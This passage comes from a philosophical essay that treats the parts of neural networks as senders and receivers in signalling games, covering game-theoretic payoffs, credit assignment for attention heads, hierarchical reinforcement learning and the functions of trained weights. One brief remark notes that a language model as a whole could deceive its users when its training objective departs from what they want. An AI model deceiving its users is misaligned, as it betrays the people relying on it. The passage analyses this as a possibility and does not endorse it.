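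If the others' choices are fixed, a protagonist's payoff changes linearly with its own weights, so it has nothing to gain only if the slope is zero. The game's Nash equilibria therefore correspond one to one with the critical points of the training problem, or with their equivalent when the weights have limits. In the two-weight example, the point where a and b are both 0 is an equilibrium. The main theorem holds for networks without loops whose activation functions are smooth and convex. Schuurmans and Zinkevich extend it to non-convex functions and to convolutional networks. Rectifiers are not smooth, so the theory covers them only by approximation. Schuurmans and Zinkevich also remark that protagonists with a common goal can still interfere with one another.

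These proofs describe units that apply fixed weights to their inputs, perhaps with a gate. An attention head multiplies activations by other activations, so neither proof applies directly to a transformer, although Balduzzi's looser 2015 description does.

Two other constructions give the parts different payoffs, but in both the players choose activations rather than weights. *The outcomes of generative AI are exactly the Nash equilibria* (2024) treats a network whose output is fed back as its input until it settles. Each layer chooses its output to minimize half the squared distance between that output and the weighted input from the layer before, plus a term specific to that layer. For a rectifier layer, this term could be zero when no entry of the output is negative and infinite otherwise. The best output is then the weighted input with its negative entries replaced by 0, which is what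 a rectifier computes. The network's settled states are exactly the Nash equilibria of this game.

With three or more layers, the game need not be a potential game, in which a single function tracks what every player gains by changing its own choice. Without such a function, the layers' payoffs don't reduce to one shared quantity. This doesn't show a conflict of interest inside the network, because a layer's payoff is highest when it computes what its weights specify, and would be just as high if those weights were useless. These payoffs can't explain why training kept a rule, so they are of little help in deciding what a signal means.

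Neary (2026), in *Neural networks and games*, works with Hopfield networks, an older type that stores patterns as memories. Each unit is in one of two states, +1 or −1, and the connection between two units has the same weight in both directions. A unit's payoff is

payoff of unit i = xᵢ × (hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ xⱼ),

where x is a unit's state, h is a fixed bias and J is the weight of a connection. Units take turns to switch to the better state. Neary proves that these networks are mathematically equivalent to a class of games in which each player has two actions and a quadratic potential tracks all the players' incentives. Stored patterns are then Nash equilibria, and retrieving a memory amounts to selecting one of them. The theorem concerns what happens as the network runs with its weights already in place. It doesn't cover layered networks or training by backpropagation.

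### Credit for a single head

If every head's payoff is the whole network's loss, the payoff doesn't measure what each head contributes. Removing a head and crediting it with the resulting rise in loss is unreliable, because other heads may perform the same function.

Suppose two heads do the same job. Removing either one leaves the loss unchanged because the other still does the job, but removing both raises the loss by 0.7, which roughly halves the probability of the right token. If we credit each head with the rise in loss when only that head is removed, both get 0, although together they lower the loss by 0.7. If we instead credit each head with the drop in loss when it is added to a network with neither head, each gets 0.7, for a total of 1.4. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages a head's contribution over every order in which the heads could be added, which gives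 each head 0.35. Only the Shapley values add up to the pair's total of 0.7, but nothing in the network makes that method the correct one.

The indirect-object circuit has the same problem. Because backup heads compensate for missing name movers, removal would greatly understate what the name movers contribute in the intact network. Removal is also a questionable guide to function in biology. Most people can live with one kidney, but both kidneys have the function of filtering blood. On the account of function that Artiga uses, a trait's function is the effect of earlier instances that explains why the trait is there. For a head, this would mean looking at how its output affected the loss during training, not at the effect of deleting it afterwards.

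There is also a more general reason why the payoffs aren't unique. Take a head's payoff to be minus the loss, and add any quantity that depends only on the other components:

payoff of head i = −loss + cᵢ(weights of all the other components).

If we add a term to the head's payoff that doesn't depend on the head's own weights, gradient descent would adjust the head in exactly the same way. Removal credit has this form, because the added term is the loss without the head, which depends only on the other components. We can therefore describe the head's payoff as the network's loss, its own removal credit, or a stranger quantity of the same form, and training would proceed identically.

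The choice can even decide whether there is any conflict. Neary gives an example with four units in a row, each linked to its neighbours with a weight of 0.25. The first two have biases towards −1 (−0.125 and −0.25) and the last two have biases towards +1 (0.25 and 0.125). Three patterns are stable, two of them intended memories and the third accidental. Applying the payoff formula gives:

| | All at +1 | All at −1 | First two at −1, last two at +1 |
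|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Unit 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Unit 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Unit 4 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Potential | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

In the first four rows, units 1 and 2 get three times as much in the second pattern as in the first, and units 3 and 4 get three times as much in the first as in the second, so their interests conflict. If every unit's payoff were the potential instead, each unit would still switch in exactly the same circumstances, because switching changes its old payoff and the potential by the same amount. But the conflict would disappear, because all four units would get the same payoff in both intended memories and their highest payoff in the accidental one.

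The parts' behavior therefore can't settle whether they have a common interest. The best argument for using the shared loss as the payoff is that training computes it, while the alternatives include terms that no update uses. That seems to me a good enough reason to describe the heads of a language model as having a common interest. This is a weaker claim than saying the same of the sexton and Revere, who could have disagreed about what to do if the British came by sea.

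### Networks whose parts have different objectives

Some networks have parts with separate objectives, because their designers wanted a division of labour that a single objective didn't produce. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, researchers have tried to train a network to choose among several "options", which are sub-policies that each run for a while. According to Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, options learned end to end tend to degenerate, so that either one option does the whole task or the network changes option at every step. Researchers usually add further terms to the objective to prevent this.

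Vezhnevets and colleagues built a game-playing network from two modules, a Manager and a Worker. Both receive the output of a shared module that processes the screen. At each step, the Manager produces a goal, a direction in a space of internal states that the Manager learns. The Worker adds up roughly the last ten goals, compresses them into 16 numbers and combines these with its own output to get a probability for each possible action.

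The two modules learn from different quantities. The Manager's update is

change in goal ∝ (reward obtained − reward expected) × gradient of cos(s₍ₜ₊₁₀₎ − sₜ, gₜ),

where s is the internal state, g is the goal, and the cosine measures how closely the actual movement over ten steps matches the goal. If the game went better than expected, training turns the goal towards the direction in which the state actually moved. If it went worse, training turns the goal away from it. The Worker's objective is the reward from the game plus α times an intrinsic reward, which is high when the state moves in the directions the Manager set. No gradient passes from the Worker back to the Manager.

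Vezhnevets and colleagues decided against training their network end to end because, they argue, the goals that one component sends to another would then have no semantic meaning and would be "just internal latent variables of the model". If they are right, messages between the components of a language model may be hard to interpret, because those components are all trained end to end.

Their ablations, which changed one feature at a time, bear on this only indirectly. One version kept the same architecture but trained the Manager's output with gradients from the Worker and had no intrinsic reward. In another, the Manager learned its goals by a standard reinforcement-learning method, and in a third the goals were absolute positions instead of directions. All three worked to some degree but scored significantly worse than the full system. When the Worker learned from the intrinsic reward alone,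 the system scored higher than these three but lower than the full version, so the Worker benefits from some share in the common payoff. The best value of α also varied by game. Higher values went with higher scores in Gravitar and Amidar, but in other games the best value could be below 1.

These results are all game scores. The version trained end to end scored lower, but that doesn't show that its internal signals were meaningless, and the paper doesn't report an attempt to interpret them. Another possible explanation for the lower scores is that separate training makes it easier to learn from rewards that come long after the actions that earned them. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are notoriously rare, the full system solved the first room in under 200 million training steps, while the comparison agent, an ordinary recurrent network, took over 300 million. In Breakout and Seaquest,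 where quick rewards seem to matter more, a version of the ordinary agent did best.

There is some direct evidence that the Manager's goals can be read. Vezhnevets and colleagues looked for the later frame that best matched each goal in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. The matches clustered at useful waypoints. Two of these, a ladder and a key, were at about the same places that other researchers had earlier chosen by hand as sub-goals. In Seaquest, a submarine game, Vezhnevets and colleagues picked a goal at random and held it fixed for a whole episode. Different goals kept the submarine in different areas, and one made it swim up for air. Merullo and colleagues tested the name mover in a similar way.

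The design also prevents the Worker from ignoring the Manager. The operation that compresses the goals has no constant term, so it can't learn to produce the same non-zero output whatever the goals are. According to Vezhnevets and colleagues, the system could disregard the Manager's input only in that way. The engineers thus ruled out the receiver's side of a pooling equilibrium through the architecture.

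The separate rewards make conflict possible, because the Worker can learn to follow goals that lower the Manager's payoff. Suppose the Manager sets a bad goal. Following it earns 0 from the game and an intrinsic reward of 1, while ignoring it earns 0.5 from the game and no intrinsic reward. If α, the weight on the intrinsic reward, is 1, the Worker gets 1 for following and 0.5 for ignoring, so it learns to follow. The Manager's payoff is the game reward, so it would do better if the Worker ignored the goal. If α is 0.3, the Worker gets only 0.3 for following, so both do better when it ignores the goal.

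Actor-critic agents are a more common example. The critic estimates how much future reward an action will bring, and the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Balduzzi includes them among his games. The critic's loss for one step is

(r + γ × Q(next state, next action) − Q(state, action))²,

where Q is the critic's estimate, r is the reward received, and γ is a discount on later reward. If the estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the next estimate is 3 and γ is 0.9, the target is 3.7 and the loss is 1.69. Training will lower the estimate of 5 even if the actor was doing very well out of it. The critic's payoff is accuracy and the actor's is reward, which makes it natural to read the critic's output as a description.

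The critic's estimate works differently from the lantern signal because, in many of these agents, the actor doesn't use it when choosing an action. The estimate affects how training changes the actor's weights, so the "act" that responds to the signal is an adjustment to the receiver's rule for choosing actions.

DreamerV3, an agent that Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, passes descriptions to its actor while it is running. Its world model learns from recorded experience to predict what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive. The actor learns to earn reward in sequences of states that the world model generates, and it takes the same kind of state as input when it plays. The actor's learning doesn't adjust the world model. The state is easy to inspect because the world model includes a decoder, trained with the rest of the model, that turns the state back into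 an image.

On the definition used here, DreamerV3's state may be a cue for the actor rather than a signal, because how the actor uses it has little effect on how the world model produces it. There is some effect, since the actor's choices determine what experience the agent collects. The Manager's goals are a better case of signalling. The Worker passes no gradient back to the Manager, but the reward that trains the Manager depends on what the Worker does with the goals. Using a separate objective to tie DreamerV3's state to observations makes the state easier to interpret, but it also weakens the case for calling it a message to the actor.

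Recent work doesn't establish that separate objectives make signals more readable in general. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) survey hierarchical reinforcement learning, the field that includes FeUdal Networks. They list interpretability among its benefits, but say that not all of its algorithms produce interpretable behaviour. They give the example of a robot that plans with skills such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor", which people can follow much more easily than forces at the joints. That plan is readable because its skills correspond to things people have words for, which a separate objective doesn't ensure. They also warn that a hierarchy poorly suited to the task can slow learning or lead to worse behaviour, so designers may have to accept these drawbacks to get a legible division of labour.

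Signals between components trained on a single loss can be interpretable. GPT-2 small was trained on one objective, and most of the signals that Franco and colleagues traced in it passed their test of interpretability. Vezhnevets and colleagues didn't test the Manager's goals in a comparable way, so this evidence doesn't show which kind of network has more interpretable signals.

### Conflict, deception and whose goal a signal serves

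When the interests of sender and receiver partly conflict, the sender can have a reason to withhold information. Artiga describes a game of Skyrms's with three equally likely states. Both players prefer the same act, A2, in the third state. In the first two, the sender prefers A3, while the receiver prefers A1 in the first and A2 in the second. At one equilibrium the sender uses the same signal for the first two states, and the receiver responds with A3. This could be stable if, for example, the receiver gets 10 for its favourite act, 8 for A3 and 0 for anything else in those states. Since it can't tell the two states apart, it would average 5 by guessing between A1 and A2, so it does better by choosing A3, the act the sender prefers.

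The components of a network trained on a single loss have no conflicting payoffs that would favor withholding information. If a head's output fails to distinguish two states, the cause must be something else, such as limited capacity, training that got stuck in a poor solution, or a distinction that didn't help predict the text. This simplifies interpretability, because researchers don't have to ask whether one head is hiding information from another.

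Deception between components is also impossible when they share one loss, because a deceptive sender gains from the receiver's mistakes. In generative adversarial networks, by contrast, the losses are opposed. In Balduzzi's version, a Forger network produces fake images and a Curator network learns to distinguish them from real ones. The Forger's payoff rises when the Curator is wrong, so a fake image is a deceptive signal in a fairly strict sense. The learning procedure reverses the sign of the gradient that it passes from the Curator to the Forger.

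Some heads in language models appear to work against the others. The negative heads in the indirect-object circuit, for instance, usually lower the score of the right name, but they may still reduce the loss by making the network less overconfident. If the network is right 90 per cent of the time and gives its answer a probability of 0.99, with the remaining 0.01 on the only alternative, the average loss is about 0.47. Lowering that probability to 0.9 reduces the average loss to about 0.33. A head that does this is therefore helping, even though it makes most individual predictions slightly worse.

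The network as a whole could still deceive its users. When a language model answers a user, the network is the sender and the user is the receiver, and the training objective may not match what the user wants.

Common interest can also lapse if the parts learn at different times. Engineers sometimes freeze the early layers of a trained network and train only the later ones on a new task. The later layers then adapt to outputs that an older objective shaped, but the early layers no longer adapt in return, so for the new task those outputs are cues rather than signals.

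We can tell from separate payoffs whose goal a signal serves, and this information is harder to replace when components share one loss. The Manager's goals serve the Manager's objective, and we can check whether the Worker follows them even when it would earn more reward from the game by ignoring them. Some proposed tests for telling descriptions from directions compare the interests of sender and receiver, so they have nothing to compare when the payoffs are identical. If the software-writing network's internal pattern for failing tests directs later layers to get the tests to pass, we can ask whether the pattern helped lower the loss during training, but not whether the component that produced it or the one that used it benefited. An unintended aim in such a network would more likely be a rule that lowered the loss on the training examples but leads to unintended behavior on new ones, rather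 than the aim of one component that had gained at the others' expense.

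## Gradient descent in place of evolved conventions

The shared loss determines which rules do well, and the network acquires its rules through gradient descent. Gradient descent differs from the natural selection and simple learning in Skyrms's models mainly in how much the sender's adjustment depends on the receiver.

### Learning from payoffs and learning from slopes

The replicator dynamics, dx/dt = x(W − W̄), uses only payoffs. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, gives the equivalent for separate generations:

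change in a rule's share = share × (relative fitness − 1),

where relative fitness is the rule's payoff divided by the population's average. If 20 per cent of senders follow a rule that pays 1.5 times the average, 30 per cent of the next generation will follow it. The reason for its success doesn't enter into the calculation.

Simple reinforcement does much the same within one pair of learners. In the standard model, the sender has an urn for each state, with balls marked M1 and M2, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, with balls marked A1 and A2. Each draws a ball from the relevant urn and follows its label. If the receiver's act is right, both put their balls back and add another of the same kind. If an urn starts with one ball of each kind, one success raises the chance of repeating that choice from 1/2 to 2/3. The sender never finds out what the receiver would have done with the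 other signal.

Experiments in which two neural networks play a Lewis game often train the sender in this way. In the usual set-up, which Ueda and Taniguchi describe in *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments*, the sender sees an object x and picks a message m, and its weights then change in proportion to

(log R(x|m) − B(x)) × ∇ log S(m|x).

Here R(x|m) is the probability the receiver gave the right object, B(x) is a baseline, and S(m|x) is the sender's probability of picking that message. If the receiver did better than the baseline, the sender becomes more likely to send the same message for that object; otherwise, it becomes less likely to. The receiver learns by ordinary backpropagation.

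A layer inside a network gets more than a score. By the chain rule,

slope of the loss for a sender's weight = (change in loss per unit of output) × (change in output per unit of message) × (change in message per unit of weight).

The middle factor depends on the receiver's weights, as though the sexton learned both whether the defence succeeded and exactly how Revere would have responded to a slightly brighter lantern. A learner with access only to payoffs could find the same slopes by changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network, but in the small GPT-2 that would take about 124 million runs per step. Backpropagation finds them all with about as much computation as one forward pass, according to *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026), because it computes each unit's error signal once and reuses it for all the weights leading into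 that unit. The paper expresses doubt that brains learn this way and reviews rules that rely on local information instead. Signalling between neurons may therefore be more like the urn model than like signalling inside a transformer.

Frank argues that natural selection and gradient descent nevertheless follow a single law. Suppose half of a population of senders have a weight of 0.2 and relative fitness 1.1, and the other half have a weight of 0.4 and relative fitness 0.9. In the next generation the average weight falls from 0.3 to 0.29. That change equals the slope of fitness against weight, −1, multiplied by the variance of the weights, 0.01. Gradient descent also multiplies a slope by a number, but uses the step size instead of the variance. As the weights in the population narrow to their average, the statistical slope becomes an ordinary gradient.

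The law divides any change into parts, and Frank says it isn't an empirical hypothesis. It shows that the two processes have the same form, but the slope has a different source in each. In a population, the slope comes from the successes and failures of variants that existed, whereas in a network, backpropagation calculates it through the receiver's weights without trying any variants.

### Two weights and two codes

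The two-weight network from the discussion of payoffs is the smallest in which this can be followed. Write w for the sender's weight and v for the receiver's. The state s is +1 or −1, the message is ws, the output is vws, and the loss is (1 − vw)²/2, which is 0 when the output equals the state. If the training steps are very small, gradient descent follows what mathematicians call the gradient flow:

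dw/dt = v(1 − vw)

dv/dt = w(1 − vw).

Each weight's rate of change has the other weight as a factor. If the sender's weight w starts at 0.3 and the receiver's weight v starts at −0.1, the receiver reverses the message and the output has the wrong sign. The sender's weight falls at a rate of 0.103, towards the negative values that would correct the sign with this receiver. The receiver's weight rises three times as fast, at 0.309, because the sender's weight is three times as large in magnitude. By the time v reaches zero, w has fallen only to about 0.28. Both then rise until they settle near w = 1.02 and v = 0.98.

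The mirrored start, w = −0.3 and v = 0.1, ends at −1.02 and −0.98. In the first run a positive message means that s is +1, and in the second it means that s is −1. Either code is perfect, but the senders and receivers aren't interchangeable:

| Loss | Receiver from the first run (v = 0.98) | Receiver from the mirrored run (v = −0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| Sender from the first run (w = 1.02) | 0 | 2 |
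| Sender from the mirrored run (w = −1.02) | 2 | 0 |

Once the weights have settled, changing only one of them raises the loss, but a different pair would have worked equally well, so the code is arbitrary in Lewis's sense. Gradient flow never changes the sign of w + v, so its starting sign determines which of the two codes the network learns. In practice the starting weights are random, so nobody chooses the code.

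Infinitely many codes work here, since any w will do if v is 1/w. A run that starts at w = 3 and v = 0.1 ends near w = 3.02 and v = 0.33. Joining its sender to the receiver from the first run gives a loss of about 1.9, although both runs use a positive message for the same state.

Training can also fail to produce a code. If the weights start as exact opposites, such as 0.2 and −0.2, both shrink to 0 and the sender's message is always 0, as in a pooling equilibrium. Any difference in the weights' sizes is enough to avoid this, much as almost every starting mixture escapes pooling under the replicator dynamics when the two states are equally likely.

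When a population uses two codes, animals that follow different codes misunderstand each other, and selection favours the more common code. A network doesn't have this problem because its sender only signals to its own receiver. Two networks can use opposite codes indefinitely without either performing worse, just as one person could tip over a pill bottle as a reminder that they have taken their pill and another as a reminder that they haven't.

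### Codes in separately trained networks

Real networks have far more equivalent codes than this. In GPT-2 small, the first matrix of an MLP block produces 3,072 numbers, which the second matrix uses. Reordering these numbers and rearranging the second matrix to match doesn't change the function the block computes, a property called permutation symmetry. The number of possible orders has more than 9,000 digits. Similarly, doubling every query and halving every key in an attention head leaves its scores unchanged. All these versions have the same next-token loss, so which one a run ends with depends on its random starting weights.

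Connecting the lower layers of one network directly to the upper layers of another should therefore fail, as the mismatched pairs do in the table. Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, put a small trainable layer between the two halves and kept all other weights fixed, a method later called model stitching. In the two-weight example, the stitching layer would be a single number, −1. Lenc and Vedaldi found that early layers of image networks were more interchangeable than late ones. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, found that networks of the same design could be stitched together with little loss of accuracy, even when one had trained on labelled images and the other without labels.

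These results suggest that separately trained networks often represent similar distinctions in different ways. They are weaker evidence that the networks share a code, because the stitching layer is trained to translate between them.

Other researchers compare networks without joining them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) discusses the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that the internal states of large models are converging because the models increasingly approximate one underlying reality. The evidence comes from kernel alignment, which measures how similar each pair of inputs is inside one network and checks whether the similarities match those in another. Huh and colleagues found that the match improved as models became larger and better, even between models of different types. Gröger and colleagues (2026)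 then showed that chance matches are also more likely in larger models. When they corrected for this, much of the alignment disappeared, though a more modest agreement about local structure remained.

Even perfect kernel alignment can't show that two networks share a code in Lewis's sense. In the two-weight example, if the similarity of two inputs is the product of their messages, it is w² when the states are the same and −w² when they differ, so the first run and its mirror image have identical similarities. Their alignment is perfect, yet the sender from one and the receiver from the other get every answer wrong together. Landau and Keren object on different grounds, arguing that a similarity of structure doesn't determine what a state represents because the state may also be correlated with many other things.

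Layers of the same network are much more compatible. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers of trained language models or swapped adjacent ones, without retraining, and the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy. All the layers of a transformer train together on one residual stream, so each has adapted to a stream that the others also use. After a swap, the layer that now comes first still receives everything it did before except its neighbour's contribution. The result suggests that most layers don't depend heavily on a message from the layer just before them. It doesn't show that a layer can use an unfamiliar code, because swapping doesn't change the code.

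### Two networks joined by a differentiable channel

Some experiments with two networks fall between the urn model and a single network. In *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025) train a sender network to turn an image into a string of symbols and a receiver network to rebuild the image from that string. Choosing one symbol out of several is a discrete step with no slope, so backpropagation would normally stop there. They replace the choice with a smooth approximation, Gumbel-Softmax, which has a slope. Training adjusts both networks together to reduce the error in the rebuilt image, and the sender's adjustment depends on the receiver's weights, just as the adjustment to w depended on v.

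The sender and receiver remain separate only in that a narrow channel connects them and one of them can be replaced. Elberg and colleagues replace the sender. After a period of joint training, they freeze both parties and train a new sender until the receiver rebuilds the same images from its messages as from the old sender's. The new sender can use different strings, because the receiver may rebuild the same image from several. They also reward the new sender for sending more varied messages. On two collections of artificial images, the resulting codes matched similar images with similar messages more closely than codes from earlier methods.

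The idea behind replacing senders is that a language tends to become simple and regular when each generation must learn it from scratch. Ordinary training of a language model lacks this pressure because no new layer ever has to learn an existing layer's code. That may be one reason internal codes are hard to read, although experiments with pictures of coloured shapes can't establish this for language models.

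Ueda and Taniguchi blur the line between two networks and one still further. They treat the sender as the half of a beta-VAE that compresses and the receiver as the half that rebuilds, and train the pair to maximise

average log R(x|m) − β × D(S(m|x), P(m)).

The first term rewards the receiver for giving the right object a high probability. D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the sender's choice of messages for an object departs from a background distribution P, and β sets the weight of this divergence. The paper shows that the usual objective of the signalling game contains a hidden P in which every message is equally likely. The two objectives are similar but not mathematically equal. A standard beta-VAE also passes a list of real numbers, whereas the game passes a string of symbols.

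The choice of P affects the code. In human languages, common words tend to be short. Chaabouni and colleagues found in 2019 that networks trained on the usual objective instead used longer messages for common objects, unless the researchers added a penalty for length, which amounts to a P that favours short messages. So the objective can determine some general properties of a code even though the pairing of symbols with objects remains arbitrary. The same is probably true inside a single network, where a penalty on large weights would discourage the code with w = 3.02, because its sum of squared weights is larger than that of the code with w = 1.02 and v = 0.98.

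### Whether training confers functions

Teleosemantics requires the sender and receiver to have functions as well as a stable code, and most of its defenders derive functions from past selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes Karen Neander's definition of a trait's function in terms of what the trait contributed to ancestors' fitness, and an attention head has no ancestors. But other theorists allow other sources of functions, and the same entry lists the spread of ideas, learning and conditioning. Justin Garson counts a process as selection if it keeps some items and not others, even if it makes no copies.

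The philosopher Nicholas Shea's account seems the easiest to apply to a network. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) lists three processes that he thinks can stabilise a function: natural selection, a contribution to the survival of an individual system, and learning from feedback. Landau and Keren describe how he deals with Swampman, an imaginary duplicate of a person that lightning creates by accident. At first Swampman's states would have no settled content, but they could gain it as he learned from his successes and failures. Similarly, a network that happened to start at w = 1.02 and v = 0.98 would work well, but its weights would have no function until training had held them there.

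Gradient descent learns from feedback, but it is less clear whether it selects anything, a doubt Coelho Mollo and Millière raise in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) allows that training can be called a form of artificial selection, but notes that, crucially, mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights in the direction of lower loss.

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, proposes a definition of selection that requires no population or reproduction. A system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and each new state is about as lasting as the one before. His example is a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters, which somebody spins at random once a second. Getting the whole phrase right in a single spin would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays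 put once it is right, ten minutes is enough, even though there is only one lock and it is never copied.

Arthur then applies the definition to neural networks. The features are the weights, which vary because each step uses a random batch of examples. States with a low loss last longer because the gradient there is small, and a small step size keeps each state close to the previous one. He answers the objection that the gradient biases the variation by arguing that breeders also control variation in their animals, and nobody denies that breeding involves selection. He says he included neural networks mostly to stimulate ideas.

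Comparing gradient descent to selective breeding is of limited help, because a breeder picks among animals that exist, while gradient descent never tries a variant and rejects it. How long a state lasts is also a poor guide to its usefulness. A ReLU that outputs zero on every training example gets no updates from the loss, so its weights may last until training ends even though the unit contributes nothing. Arthur defines an adaptation as whatever makes a state last, so those weights would count as one.

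A better argument for functions doesn't depend on calling gradient descent a form of selection. A function is supposed to explain why a thing is there. Suppose noise pushes w from 1.02 up to 1.1 while v stays at 0.98. The product is then about 1.08, and the gradient moves w back down at a rate of about 0.08. The sender's weight stays where it is because of what its message does when this receiver uses it. Biologists recognise something similar in maintenance selection, which keeps removing harmful mutations long after a trait has spread to everyone. Training corrects the departure without any rival variant, but the message's effect still explains why the weight stays where it is. That seems enough for a function on Shea's account, though not on Neander's definition.

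A component such as an attention head can have a function even though training adjusts individual weights. An argument modelled on the gene's-eye view of evolution would give functions only to the weights, but selection acts on hearts by changing which genes persist, and pumping blood is still the heart's function.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, raises a more basic objection. She argues that teleosemantics can say what a state represents only where something downstream already uses such states to guide behaviour, so it can't explain how representation begins. At the start of training, nothing in a network uses states this way. The two-weight network shows that organised use doesn't have to come before the message, because v starts out reversing the message at random strength and the two weights become coordinated together. Wu might accept this and still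 deny that the result is a representation in her sense, which requires that downstream use be sensitive to what the state is about and that the state be able to be wrong by the system's own standards. She thinks a network's trained states may be only compressed statistics.

If components do acquire functions, further training can change them. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) compares language models with Play-Doh, which a manufacturer sold as a wallpaper cleaner until children started playing with it. Pre-training stabilises whatever helps to predict the next token, while later training often stabilises whatever scores well with a reward model, a second network trained on people's preferences between answers. Some philosophers of biology hold that recent selection fixes a trait's function, which is why a penguin's flippers aren't for flying. On that view, fine-tuning could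 change a head's function without much changing its output on any given text, if a different effect of that output now keeps the head's weights in place.

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) accepts that training may give a model functions but finds it hard to identify any in pre-training that involve the world outside the text. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory analyses one algorithm that learns a vector for each word. He argues that these vectors describe something more modest, the contexts in which the words appear. His analysis doesn't extend to messages between the layers of a transformer.

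### Signals, cues and weights

Messages between components that train together are signals rather than cues, because the receiver's weight v affects how the sender's weight w changes: dw/dt = v(1 − vw). If v were 0, w would not change.

We can't establish this from good performance alone. Suppose an engineer blocks the gradient between the two weights, so that only the receiver learns. If training starts from w = 0.3 and v = −0.1, the sender's weight stays at 0.3 and the receiver's rises to about 3.33, making their product 1. The loss is still 0, but the message is now a cue. A finished network with those weights would look just like one whose sender and receiver had adapted to each other, so we need the training history to tell them apart.

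In the indirect-object circuit, the updates to the S-inhibition heads probably came partly through the name movers, provided that the name movers were already using the position signal while the S-inhibition heads were still changing. Wang and colleagues studied only the finished network, but someone could check this by training the model again with the gradient from the name movers to the S-inhibition heads blocked. If the S-inhibition heads developed in the same way, their output would be a cue for the name movers rather than a signal, and some other use would have to explain why the heads produce it.

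The same activation can be a signal for one reader and a cue for another. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from a network's activations, while keeping the network's weights fixed. The probe does not affect how the network produces those activations, so they are cues for the probe, even if they are signals for later layers. A successful probe therefore shows only that the activations carry information about that fact.

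Weights need a different treatment. Godfrey-Smith compares several kinds of memory by how information gets in and out. A Turing machine writes marks on a tape and later reads them, as a person does with a diary. Most neuroscientists think the brain also makes marks in response to experience, but that these marks change later behaviour without anything reading them. DNA has a reader but no writer, because evolution is "just something that happens".

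Activations are similar to the diary because one component computes a vector and a later one uses it. When a language model generates text, the software usually stores the keys and values from earlier positions, and attention heads working on later tokens use them. The stored keys and values are messages from one time to another, like Kate's tipped bottle.

Weights are more like DNA in having no writer. Backpropagation doesn't count as one, even though it changes the weights in response to examples and the changes prove useful later. A sender in Lewis's model has a rule that can change depending on how its signals turn out, but the formula for updating the weights stays the same however the resulting weights perform, unless an engineer intervenes. Weights also lack the separate reader that DNA has, because a head's matrices are themselves its rule for responding to the stream.

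The weights can be so intricate without a sender because gradient descent accumulates useful structure in them over many steps, as natural selection does in DNA over many generations. This is true whether or not we call gradient descent selection.

Godfrey-Smith also thinks a genome is more like a remembered song or routine, which records what to do. He disagrees with Richard Dawkins, who suggested that our genomes contain a description of the worlds our ancestors lived in. If a network's weights are like a genome in this respect, they record what to compute and don't describe the text it trained on. The channel that Merullo and colleagues found in the weights of GPT-2 small is consistent with this. The weights determine how the name mover responds to the S-inhibition heads, and they stay the same whether "John" came first or second, while the activation that passes along the channel changes.

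## Activations that many components read

Lewis's sexton signals to one receiver, but a head in a transformer writes to a stream that every later component can read. In GPT-2 small, 80 components can read the output of a head in layer 5, counting layers from 0. These are the 72 heads in the six later layers, the seven MLP blocks from layer 5 onward, and the output map, which is the matrix that converts the final stream into a score for each token. The MLP block in layer 5 is included because it comes after that layer's heads. A head in layer 0 has 145 possible readers, and a head in layer 11 has two.

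The number grows if we count a head's query, key and value separately, since information from an earlier head can enter any of them. Merullo and colleagues examined one example of each in GPT-2 small. The S-inhibition heads affect the name mover's query, heads that record the previous word affect the induction heads' keys, and the duplicate-token heads affect the S-inhibition heads' values. The output of the layer-5 head could then make a difference in 72 × 3 + 7 + 1 = 224 places.

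If every reader used the output differently, it would be hard to say what the output means. The problem is smaller than you would expect from the number of readers, because each one reads only part of the stream.

### Reading a projection

A component reads the stream by multiplying it by its own weights, so it responds only to how far the stream points in certain directions. To read a vector along a direction of length 1, we multiply the matching entries and add the results. The vector (3, 4) reads as 3 along (1, 0), 4 along (0, 1), and 5 along (0.6, 0.8) (3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5). Along (0.8, −0.6) it reads as 0, so a component that reads only that direction would get nothing from this activation.

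A head's query in GPT-2 small depends on 64 directions in a stream of 768 numbers. Changes in the other directions affect the query only through a rescaling that GPT-2 applies to the whole stream. The channels that Merullo and colleagues found use far fewer directions. Each S-inhibition head affects the name mover mainly through one direction, and duplicate-token head 3.0 affects the S-inhibition heads through two.

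One activation can hold several messages, because components that read it along different directions, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), can get numbers that vary independently. The first number could concern the subject of a sentence and the second its tense. The output of the S-inhibition heads, for example, carries both the position of the repeated name and the name itself. One message can also have several uses. If two heads both read along (0.6, 0.8), they get the same number, but one may use it to move its attention while the other uses it to choose what to copy.

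An activation alone doesn't determine whether it carries one message or several. We can describe (3, 4) as 3 units of one message plus 4 units of another, or as 5 units of a single message, and both descriptions give the same vector. Only the weights of the components that read the activation can give us a reason to prefer one description.

### Superposition

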